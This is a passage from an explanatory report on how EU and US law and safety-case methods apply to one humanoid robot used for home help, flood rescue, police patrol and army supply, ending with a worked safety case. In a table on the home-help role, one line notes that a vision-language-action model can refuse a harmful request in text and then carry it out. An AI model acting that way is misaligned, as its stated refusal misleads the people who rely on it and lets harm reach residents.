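If a company sells the winch as an attachment for this robot, it counts as interchangeable equipment, meaning a device that the operator fits to give a machine a new function. Under the guide, the manufacturer of the winch must specify which robots the winch fits and show that the combination is safe. The winch also needs its own declaration and CE mark.

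A winch that hoists people is on a list of higher-risk machinery if they could fall more than 3 metres. A notified body, which is an outside assessor, must approve it unless the maker follows official standards that cover every relevant requirement. The ISO drafts for humanoids don't cover hoisting casualties, so the winch would probably need a notified body's approval. The neural network that decides whom to rescue first might not need such approval. It may still count as high-risk under the AI Act, which lists systems for emergency patient triage, but developers can assess most systems on that list themselves.

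If the city's workshop builds its own winch for the robot, the city takes on the manufacturer's duties only if the change is a "substantial modification". A change qualifies only if it meets three conditions. The original manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it requires either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or strength.

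| Unplanned change | Effect on risk | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|---|
| A heavy winch | The robot tips over more easily and needs a counterweight | Yes |
| Rescue force limits | The robot can grip harder | Only if they require new protective devices and changes to the safety controls |
| Software that lets the robot follow strangers | It frightens people and invades their privacy | Probably not |

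The definition works for winches but works poorly for changes in a robot's judgement. Machinery law doesn't count intrusion on privacy as a hazard, so a robot could become much more intrusive without legally counting as a changed machine.

Because planned changes don't count, a maker that designs the robot for four roles has to assess all four before selling it. If the maker plans only for housework, the city may have to take responsibility for the robot in the other three roles, including for a neural network the city can't inspect.

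The AI Act has a similar rule for anyone who changes the purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk. The original developer must give the new one information to help it comply, and the 2026 amendment added fines for breaking this duty. But a developer that has clearly ruled out high-risk use does not have to help. Google DeepMind bans safety-critical uses of its planner, so the city might have the legal duties but not the documents it needs to fulfil them.

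### Police patrol

Both the European Union's older directive and the new Regulation exclude machinery "specially designed and constructed for military or police purposes". According to the Commission's guide, this means machines designed for defence or for maintaining order. Ordinary machines that the police use are still covered. The city robot would probably stay under machinery law while on patrol, because its maker designed it for several purposes. A police version with hands made for restraining people could fall outside that law, and national rules would then have to cover it.

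Under the AI Act, the robot's status depends on what it does on patrol. Warning cyclists would probably not make it high-risk, but functions that profile suspects or assess the reliability of evidence could be high-risk. The Act largely forbids police to match faces against a watch list in real time in public places, with exceptions such as searching for certain missing people. Even then, a judge or an independent authority must normally approve it first.

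*Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a legal commentary, explains that public authorities must also assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it. High-risk systems must be registered in a central EU database, but the public can't see the entries for law enforcement. These duties address the robot's effect on people's rights, which machinery law largely ignores. National police law still decides whether an officer may order the robot to open a door or hold someone.

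The 2026 amendment can exempt later units of a model from the high-risk duties for police uses until August 2030 if the first unit goes on sale before 2 December 2027 and the design doesn't change significantly. A maker that retrains its system every month could lose this exemption at any update. The rule is reasonable, but it gives makers a reason to delay safety improvements.

Security work can blur the boundary further. Verfassungsblog points out that public security, which the AI Act covers, is hard to separate in practice from national security, which the Act excludes. If the robot guards a railway station after a terrorist threat, the police and a privacy regulator could disagree about whether that is public or national security.

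### Army supply

Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". According to *Recital 24* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, if a developer sells a system for both military and civilian use, the Act covers the product, but the army's own use of it remains excluded. The exclusion also applies when an army uses a purely civilian system, with or without modification.

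Under machinery law, by contrast, the city robot remains an ordinary machine when soldiers use it, so its civilian declaration doesn't automatically lapse. But the declaration gives little assurance that the robot is safe for the new job, because the maker may never have assessed the risks of gunfire or of carrying ammunition.

The exclusion is less clear when soldiers help civilians. ECNL (2022), a European non-profit law organisation, asked whether an army's peacekeeping or humanitarian mission counted as a military purpose under the draft Act. Recital 24 lists humanitarian purposes among the uses that bring a military system under the Act, so a robot that soldiers use for flood relief should probably comply. However, a recital only helps courts interpret a law and can't override its articles.

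Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Governments conduct these reviews themselves and don't have to publish them. The United States is not a party to the protocol but reviews its weapons under Pentagon policy.

An unarmed robot that carries batteries or food would not normally need a weapons review. The case for a review is strong if the army uses the robot to place an explosive charge against a door. Sending target coordinates is harder to classify, because a sensor can contribute to an attack without being a weapon. It is prudent to review the robot before using it to place charges or send coordinates.

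Even a favourable weapons review would be poor evidence that the robot is safe in a home. The review assesses whether an army can use the weapon lawfully, so the city couldn't learn from it how often the robot falls on stairs.

The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons are similarly limited in scope. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the Red Cross called for a binding treaty by 2026, but government experts in Geneva had a narrower mandate to agree on elements of a possible instrument. Their draft text covered systems that combine weapons with technology that can select and engage targets without human intervention. An agreement based on that text would not cover an unarmed supply robot, even one that walks autonomously.

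### The same robot in an American city

In the United States, no civilian federal agency would normally have to approve the robot's safety before it started any of the four jobs, unless its maker sold it as a medical device. Federal law relies much more on reports, inspections and lawsuits after something goes wrong.

| Role | Main federal rule | Who checks | Proof needed before use |
|---|---|---|---|
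| Home help | Consumer product safety law | The Consumer Product Safety Commission, mainly after problems appear | No general approval or humanoid test |
| Flood rescue | The employer's duty to protect workers from serious recognised hazards | Federal or state workplace inspectors | No robot certificate |
| Police patrol | The Fourth Amendment's limits on searches and seizures | Courts | Usually a warrant to search a home, but no test of the robot |
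| Army supply | Military safety and purchasing rules | The armed forces | A risk assessment to the military's own standards |

Consumer law covers the robot most clearly if its maker also sells the model to households. Once a maker learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard, it must generally report the defect within 24 hours. Workplace law protects the rescue crew but not the person they are rescuing. Federal inspectors don't cover city employees, though many states run approved programmes that do.

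In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment requires police force to be objectively reasonable. In *Torres v. Madrid* (2021), it held that physical force used with intent to restrain is a seizure even if the person gets away. If an officer orders a patrol robot to hold a suspect, a court could treat the robot's grip as the officer's use of force. But if the robot grabs a resident because its rescue rules are still active, no officer intended to restrain her. She might have to rely on ordinary injury law, even though a police robot harmed her.

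The January 2023 version of Pentagon Directive 3000.09 governs autonomy in weapon systems and excludes unarmed platforms. It requires realistic testing of armed systems and appropriate human judgement over the use of force. Senior officials must also approve some types before development and again before use. The directive calls for new testing if machine learning changes how a system operates, a rule that would also make sense for the movement software of an unarmed supply robot.

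### Coming home from the army

Suppose the robot returns to home help after 18 months on a supply road. EU machinery law concentrates its checks on a product's first sale or first use, and lending a robot and getting it back counts as neither. If the army has fitted armour that makes the robot less stable, the rules on substantial modification may apply. A worn gearbox is not a modification, and retraining might not count as one either, even if it has taught the robot to push past people.

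Other laws partly fill this gap. EU workplace rules require employers to have equipment inspected after exceptional events that could make it dangerous, though these rules are meant to protect workers. Under Recital 24 of the AI Act, anyone who moves a military AI system into civilian use should ensure that it complies with the Act. The city would therefore have duties under the Act, but the duties for high-risk systems might not apply if the robot only did housework.

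If a European army sold, rather than lent, a military model that had never been on the civilian market, the sale could count as the model's first appearance there, and the full machinery requirements would then apply. The riskier case is a home model that returns from military use with the same serial number and CE mark.

A sensible rule would require a new civilian inspection after any military service, whether or not the army reported modifying the robot. Technicians would replace all its software with a signed civilian version, measure its joints, grip and stopping distance, and repeat the household tests. Makers could object that this is excessive after a week of carrying blankets, and a shorter inspection might be enough in that case. After long service, inspection could cost more than a new robot at 1X's household price of $20,000, so the city might do better to let the army keep the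 used one.

### Records that civilians can't see

Machinery law requires a robot to be able to keep a log of its safety software versions for five years after each upload. If the robot has self-evolving behaviour, it must also be able to record how its safety software makes decisions and keep those data for a year. National authorities can request both sets of records to check compliance.

After the robot had been away for 18 months, the required retention period for its pre-loan decision data would have ended. The army might also have erased or classified its own data. A civilian inspector could then find out exactly which software the robot had in 2027, but not what happened on the day in 2028 when it dropped a casualty.

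Governments have legitimate reasons for secrecy. Detailed fall records could show an enemy which slopes or surfaces to use against the robots, and complete logs would reveal supply routes. Recital 24 bases the military exclusion partly on defence policy and international law, and treats national security as the sole responsibility of each member state.

The city doesn't need most of this information. An army could provide a short service record with total hours, falls, overloads, repairs and software versions, but no places or dates. Inspectors with security clearance could compare a sample of these records with the originals. The Machinery Regulation already protects confidential information that national authorities exchange, so a similar arrangement with defence ministries would have some precedent. If a ministry refused to provide even the short record, the city should treat the robot's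 history as unknown and keep it out of homes.

### Who pays after a switch

Suppose the returned robot crushes a resident's hand because carrying ammunition damaged its wrist and the army's software hid the warning. The maker can argue that the wrist was sound when it sold the robot, and the city can argue that it had no way to know about the damage. The army may have the only evidence and may also be legally protected from lawsuits.

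The EU's new product liability directive improves the resident's position. It counts software as a product, and a company can be liable for defects that arise from updates under its control. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control can also be liable as its manufacturer. If a defendant fails to disclose court-ordered evidence, the court must presume the product was defective unless the defendant proves otherwise. But this presumption may not help the resident if the maker is the defendant and the army has the logs.

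American law can make it harder for an injured person to get compensation. A soldier generally can't sue the federal government for injuries connected with military service. Under *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a contractor can escape liability for a design defect in military equipment if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. These rules were made for military service, and it isn't clear how far a maker could rely on the *Boyle* rule after the robot returned to a home.

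Perlo and colleagues want governments to clarify liability for robots. For a shared robot, the simplest reform would require whichever organisation controlled it at the time to pay the injured person first. It could then recover the money from the maker, the city or the army, whichever caused the fault. At each handover, both sides would sign a record of the time, the software version and any known damage.

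Armies would probably resist accepting civilian liability in a war zone. Exempting combat losses would be reasonable, but it would be much less reasonable to exempt a defence ministry that returned a damaged robot to a household without disclosing the damage. Makers might object that owners would blame them for every hidden fault, but a signed handover record would also protect a maker whose robot left the factory in good condition.

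## A worked safety case for one robot with four roles

Suppose an independent assessor has to decide, at the end of 2026, which of the city robot's four jobs it may do. She needs a document that connects the evidence on stopping, judgement and role changes, and shows which conclusions depend on which facts. The safety case below is invented, but it uses published methods and existing evidence.

### How engineers write the argument down

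*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes safety cases in terms of claims, arguments and evidence, the same elements as in the factory arm's case. For the city robot, one claim might be that it stops before the top stair, with measured stopping distances as the evidence. The argument may also rely on an assumption it doesn't prove, for example that the floor is dry.

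Many engineers draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which Tim Kelly developed in 1998. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that starts from the claim that a control system is acceptably safe to operate. One branch contains the claim that the engineers have dealt with every hazard they identified, and splits it into a claim for each hazard, down to the supporting evidence. The diagram also records the assumption that they identified all the hazards. That assumption may be reasonable for a light curtain, but it is very hard to defend for a robot that will attempt whatever someone asks.

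An argument can follow the notation and still be unsound. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) reports criticism that safety cases are prone to confirmation bias and deal poorly with uncertainty. A team paid by the maker to argue that a robot is safe will tend to conclude that it is. The assessor should therefore ask for the strongest reason to doubt each part of the case, as well as the evidence supporting that part.

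### Methods for learned and autonomous systems

The University of York publishes methods for two levels of the problem. One of them, AMLAS, deals with a single learned component, such as the network that detects people. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages, from deciding what the component must do for the system to be safe, through data, training and testing, to installation. In its example, a car has to identify pedestrians near a crossing from 50 metres away. For the network, this becomes a rule that the box it draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box containing the whole person.

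*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a pedestrian detector for emergency braking and notes that the process produces 34 items of safety evidence. The city robot's person detector could go through the same process. Its vision-language-action model is a harder case because AMLAS was written mainly for networks that learn from fixed, labelled data, especially for classification, and nobody has an equivalent of the 10% rule for an instruction such as "carry the soup carefully".

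York's other method, SACE, covers the whole machine. In *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) start from the claim that a system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. They then argue separately about its safety inside and outside the conditions it was designed for. A system might be outside those conditions because a human operator has taken control or because it has strayed. The city robot would also leave the conditions for one role whenever it switched to any of the other three. SACE includes guidance on recognising the boundary of the design conditions and crossing it safely, which the city could adapt for role changes.

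SACE covers only work done before release, and it assumes that "sufficiently safe" has already been defined. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) describes SACE as a method for complex but known domains. A block of flats fits that description much better than a supply road in a war.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, also requires a safety case. It lists topics that the case must address, including changes over a product's life, but OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* notes that it sets no pass mark or acceptable level of risk. The first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), based its detailed prompts on light road vehicles. The third added self-driving trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). So the assessor would probably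 have to write her own prompts about baths, stairs and frail residents.

The city therefore has to decide how safe the robot must be. AMLAS suggests an existing system as one possible benchmark. For home help, the benchmark might be a human carer. For a flood in which no crew can reach the building, it might be no rescue at all, which would justify accepting much more risk.

### The top claim and its seven parts

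The top claim names the robot, the jobs, the places and an expiry date. With its current hardware and software, the robot is acceptably safe until 30 June 2027 for:

- housework and physical help in 40 named flats;
- foot patrol beside an officer in four pedestrian streets;
- finding people and carrying them out of the same block of flats in a flood;
- carrying supplies along one army route between two depots.

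The assessor can reject the claim for one role and keep the rest. If the city claimed only that the robot was safe in all four roles together, a problem in the flood role would defeat the claim for housework too.

Seven parts support the list. Wei, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *ACCESS*, explain that engineers can keep the argument for each component in its own module and connect the modules through contracts. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) gives the basic rule that each module must justify its guarantee, provided that its assumptions about everything outside it hold. For example, the part on the safety layer guarantees that the robot stays within the active limits, on the assumption that someone has activated the right ones.

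| Part | Claim | Evidence needed | Evidence in late 2026 | Strongest doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware and safety layer | The robot stays within the active limits and can always reach a safe state. | Failure rates for the whole chain from sensor to standstill | Certified sensors and controllers, and twelve successful stops by a Unitree G1 | Nobody knows how often the balancing software fails. |
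| Home help | The robot does not seriously hurt residents or cause fires. | Contact limits for frail people, and household tests on the real robot | Pain tests on healthy adults, and household benchmarks | A model can refuse a harmful request in text and then carry it out. |
| Police patrol | The robot does not fall on, block or restrain anyone. | Trials in crowds, and tests of whose orders it follows | Humanoids on daily traffic duty in Hangzhou | No benchmark tests whether it understands police authority. |
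| Flood rescue | The robot saves more people than it endangers. | Trials in moving water with a person's weight | Simulation, and stops on dry floors | Stopping can drown the person it is carrying. |
| Army supply | The robot does not endanger soldiers or civilians on the route. | Trials on the route with damaged radio links | A short trial of two Phantoms in Ukraine | The city can't see the army's records. |
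| Role changes | The active limits always match the authorised role. | A proof of the switching logic, and tests with deliberate faults | A checked mode switch in a model of a nuclear inspection robot | The real software may differ from the model. |
| Changes after release | No change takes effect until engineers have rechecked the claims it affects. | Fixed software versions and a record of what depends on what | Tools that update arguments about ordinary control software | Retraining can change any behaviour. |

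The doubt about hardware matters most because all four roles depend on a stop that nobody can yet certify, and better household tests would not remove that doubt. The home part has its own gap. Kim and colleagues find weak mathematical support for long jobs with a lot of physical contact, and helping someone in the bath is one of those jobs. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) adds that safety benchmarks have not kept pace with what vision-language-action models can do.

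Evidence for the army role is thin even in research projects. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) compares case studies from several fields and lists only preliminary, scenario-based evidence for its defence example, CoHoMa, where guaranteeing key behaviour in the field remains an open problem. According to the survey, a mining project also needs stronger evidence about harsh underground conditions. A muddy supply road would raise similar questions, and someone may also be trying to destroy the robot.

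### What practitioners said a case must cover

Regulators and engineers discussed simpler robots along the same lines at the British workshop that Abeywickrama and colleagues describe. Separate groups considered rail, nuclear, underwater and drone robots.

The rail group wanted proof that a robot would not stray into operational areas. It also thought that using off-the-shelf equipment brought extra responsibility for integrating the parts. The city robot could stray into the wrong flat, so the home part of the case needs a claim about how the robot knows where it is. The city would also have to show that a planner from one developer and an action model from another work safely together.

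The nuclear group advised limiting safety claims to the autonomous parts of the system, relying on proven technology, and considering hardware that compensates for software errors. A wheeled robot can follow this advice by using ordinary brakes, but a walking robot depends on software to stay upright.

The underwater group was concerned about changing conditions, such as the difference between inshore and offshore work, and about performance that declines over many repetitions. A home robot, too, should handle its thousandth load of laundry as carefully as its first. The drone group wanted the case to cover unsafe decisions as well as technical failures. A robot that forced the wrong door would have made an unsafe decision even if all its motors worked.

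Workshop participants also asked for evidence about every mode of operation, including fallback modes, and for tests showing that the AI and the safety system are independent. That independence would be hard to show for the city robot. In the Siemens cell, the robot's own balancing software carried out the emergency stop. If the same software keeps the robot upright during normal work, one fault could both cause a fall and prevent a safe stop.

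### When the rescue force limit stays on

The link between the home and rescue roles shows why each part of the safety case has to include its assumptions. In an example with invented values, the home settings limit the force of any contact with a person to 100 newtons, roughly the weight of a 10 kg bag. The rescue settings allow 300 newtons for a firmer grip.

The home part argues that contact of up to 100 newtons doesn't seriously injure the residents of the 40 flats, and that the robot never exceeds this force at home. It can support the first claim with medical evidence, but needs two other parts of the case for the second. If *F* is the contact force and *L* is the active limit, the reasoning is

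$$\underbrace{F \le L}_{\text{safety layer}} \quad\text{and}\quad \underbrace{L = 100\ \text{N}}_{\text{role change}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad F \le 100\ \text{N}$$

Suppose the robot returns from a flood and starts housework with the 300-newton limit still active. The safety layer is working as designed, so no alarm goes off. In the collision formula, the permitted speed for a given part of the body is proportional to the force limit. The robot is therefore allowed to move three times as fast, and a collision could put nine times as much energy into a resident's arm.

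| Claim | Status with the rescue limit active at home |
|---|---|
| The safety layer enforces the active limit. | True |
| Contact of up to 100 newtons does not seriously injure residents. | True, but no longer enough |
| The home limit is active whenever the robot can move in a home. | False |
| Contact with the robot does not seriously injure residents. | Unsupported |
| The robot is acceptably safe for home help. | Unsupported |
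| The active limits match the role on patrol, in floods and on army work. | In doubt until engineers find the cause |

The assessor should withdraw the robot from homes because she no longer has a reason to believe that it is safe there, even though it may be. She should also suspend the other roles if they use the same switching software, because the fault that left the rescue limit on in a kitchen could leave the home limit on in a flood. If engineers trace the fault to one damaged file, the other roles can resume sooner.

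To prevent this, the part on role changes has to show that the home force limit works, as well as that the robot loaded the right file. Before it leaves its charging frame, the robot could press its hand against a force gauge fixed to the frame while the main controller commands a harder push than the home limit allows. The safety computer would unlock the legs only if the gauge showed that the push stopped at 100 newtons. The test uses an outside gauge because floodwater may have damaged the robot's own sensor. If that sensor read 40% too low, the robot would stop pushing when it measured 100 newtons, but the true force would be about 167.

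Even an accurate gauge reading would not show that the grip is safe. If the rescue crew fitted metal hooks with a tenth of the contact area of the padded hands, the same 100 newtons would produce ten times the pressure. The rescue settings may also make the robot keep hold of someone who pulls away, so a resident could be unable to get free even though the grip never exceeded the home limit. The home part of the case should therefore require padded hands and a rule that the robot lets go when someone pulls away, as well as the force limit. Engineers will probably overlook some assumption like these, so the case should include a way to add new ones after near misses.

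### Keeping the argument up to date

A safety case can become wrong as soon as someone changes the robot. Updating it by hand is slow, and recent tools automate part of the work. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) presents one such tool, PRISM2GSN. When an engineer saves a changed safety property, the tool checks it against a mathematical model of the robot and rewrites the matching part of the argument with the new result.

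The example is a nuclear inspection robot with three modes. It patrols at full speed, slows down when radiation passes one threshold and halts at a higher one. Outside normal patrol, it ignores operator requests that might override its safety rules. The team wrote a formal check that each radiation reading leads to the correct speed command. They also ran two checks to confirm that the controller can't get stuck, the simpler of which explored 209 states and 415 transitions.

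A controller that only chooses between the city robot's roles could be small enough for the same treatment. The result would be among the strongest evidence in the case, because it would cover every sequence of orders in the model, including ones that no tester had thought of. But it would apply only to the model, and Wei and colleagues stress that engineers have to connect a formal model to the real software and hardware before its proofs mean anything for safety. The gauge in the charging frame is one such connection.

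Yan and colleagues automated more of the process and tried their method on several machines, including a mail-delivery robot and a safety monitor for an underwater vehicle. The method can produce new evidence automatically when the design changes, but if the safety requirements change, someone first has to restate them in a restricted form of English. A new motor controller might need little manual work, but an engineer would have to define "following" before adding a ban on following strangers.

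Other tools help identify what a change affects. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), a paper on software agents, gives the example of a payment provider that changes its access policy. The developers can trace that policy to every contract whose proof uses it. Similarly, if the robot's padded hands were replaced with metal hooks, the city could trace the change to every claim about contact.

Tracing the links works much less well for a neural network. Retraining a vision-language-action model could affect almost every claim about what the robot does, so the assessor would have to recheck nearly everything. Lee and colleagues warn that outside suppliers can update a model without the control of the system owner, in this case the city. This undermines the idea of freezing an approved version. The city's contract should forbid such updates until the robot has passed its tests again.

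Abeywickrama and colleagues also propose monitors that would reopen a claim while the robot is in use. If a sensor violated an assumption, or confidence in a claim fell below a set level such as 0.95, the tool would mark the claim for review. So far they have built only the part that works before release, and they leave learned components to future work. Late in 2026, the city would still need a person to notice that the floodwater had damaged a sensor and work out which claims depended on it.

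### The verdict for each role

The assessor cannot approve any of the four roles unconditionally, because each relies on a stop function whose failure rate is unknown. They can still approve work in which the robot is unlikely to hit anyone if it falls or fails to stop.

| Role | Verdict | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Home help | Approve with conditions | Light housework while residents are out or behind a closed door. No physical help, cooking or cleaning chemicals. |
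| Police patrol | Approve with conditions | A fixed post behind a rail, with an officer present. No walking in crowds, restraint, following or entry to homes. |
| Flood rescue | Refuse | Reconsider after trials with weighted dummies in moving water, and approval of any equipment that lifts people. |
| Army supply | Refuse | Reconsider for a fenced depot with trained staff. |

The home conditions are strict, but they still allow useful work. A robot that falls over in an empty bedroom may damage furniture without hurting anyone. Someone should check the room afterwards, in case the robot has left a blanket on a heater. The conditions exclude the help a frail resident might want most, such as an arm to hold on the stairs. The assessor could allow this once researchers have established contact limits for frail people and a maker can show how often its robot falls.

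The police post has the best precedent, but Hangzhou's experience is limited evidence of safety. If all 15 of its robots had worked 8.5 hours a day for 200 days without hurting anyone, that would be evidence only that they injure someone less than about once in 8,500 hours. The rail makes up for some of this uncertainty, and should be at least two metres from the robot on every side so that a 1.75-metre robot would land inside the rail if it toppled over. The city could reasonably question whether a robot that stands behind a rail needs legs.

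Refusing the rescue role could also do harm, since the robot might one day have saved someone. The strongest argument for approving it is that a risky rescue is better than none. That argument applies when every alternative has failed, and national guidance already lets British fire commanders depart from procedure to save life. A commander might send an unapproved robot to a child whom nobody else can reach. Without approval, the city can't include the robot in its flood plan or use it as a reason to employ fewer rescuers.

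Engineers have good safety methods for factory cells, and a fenced army supply depot is much more like a factory cell than a wartime road is. Soldiers at the depot can learn to stay behind a light curtain, and the army could let the assessor watch. The army may still decide to use the robot on the road under its own rules. If it does, the home and police approvals should lapse until the robot has passed a civilian inspection.

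Approving only two roles also makes role changes simpler. Neither role needs more than 100 newtons of contact force, and a technician can make each change in a workshop. The city should delete the 300-newton settings from the robot so that no mistake in changing roles can leave them active in a home.
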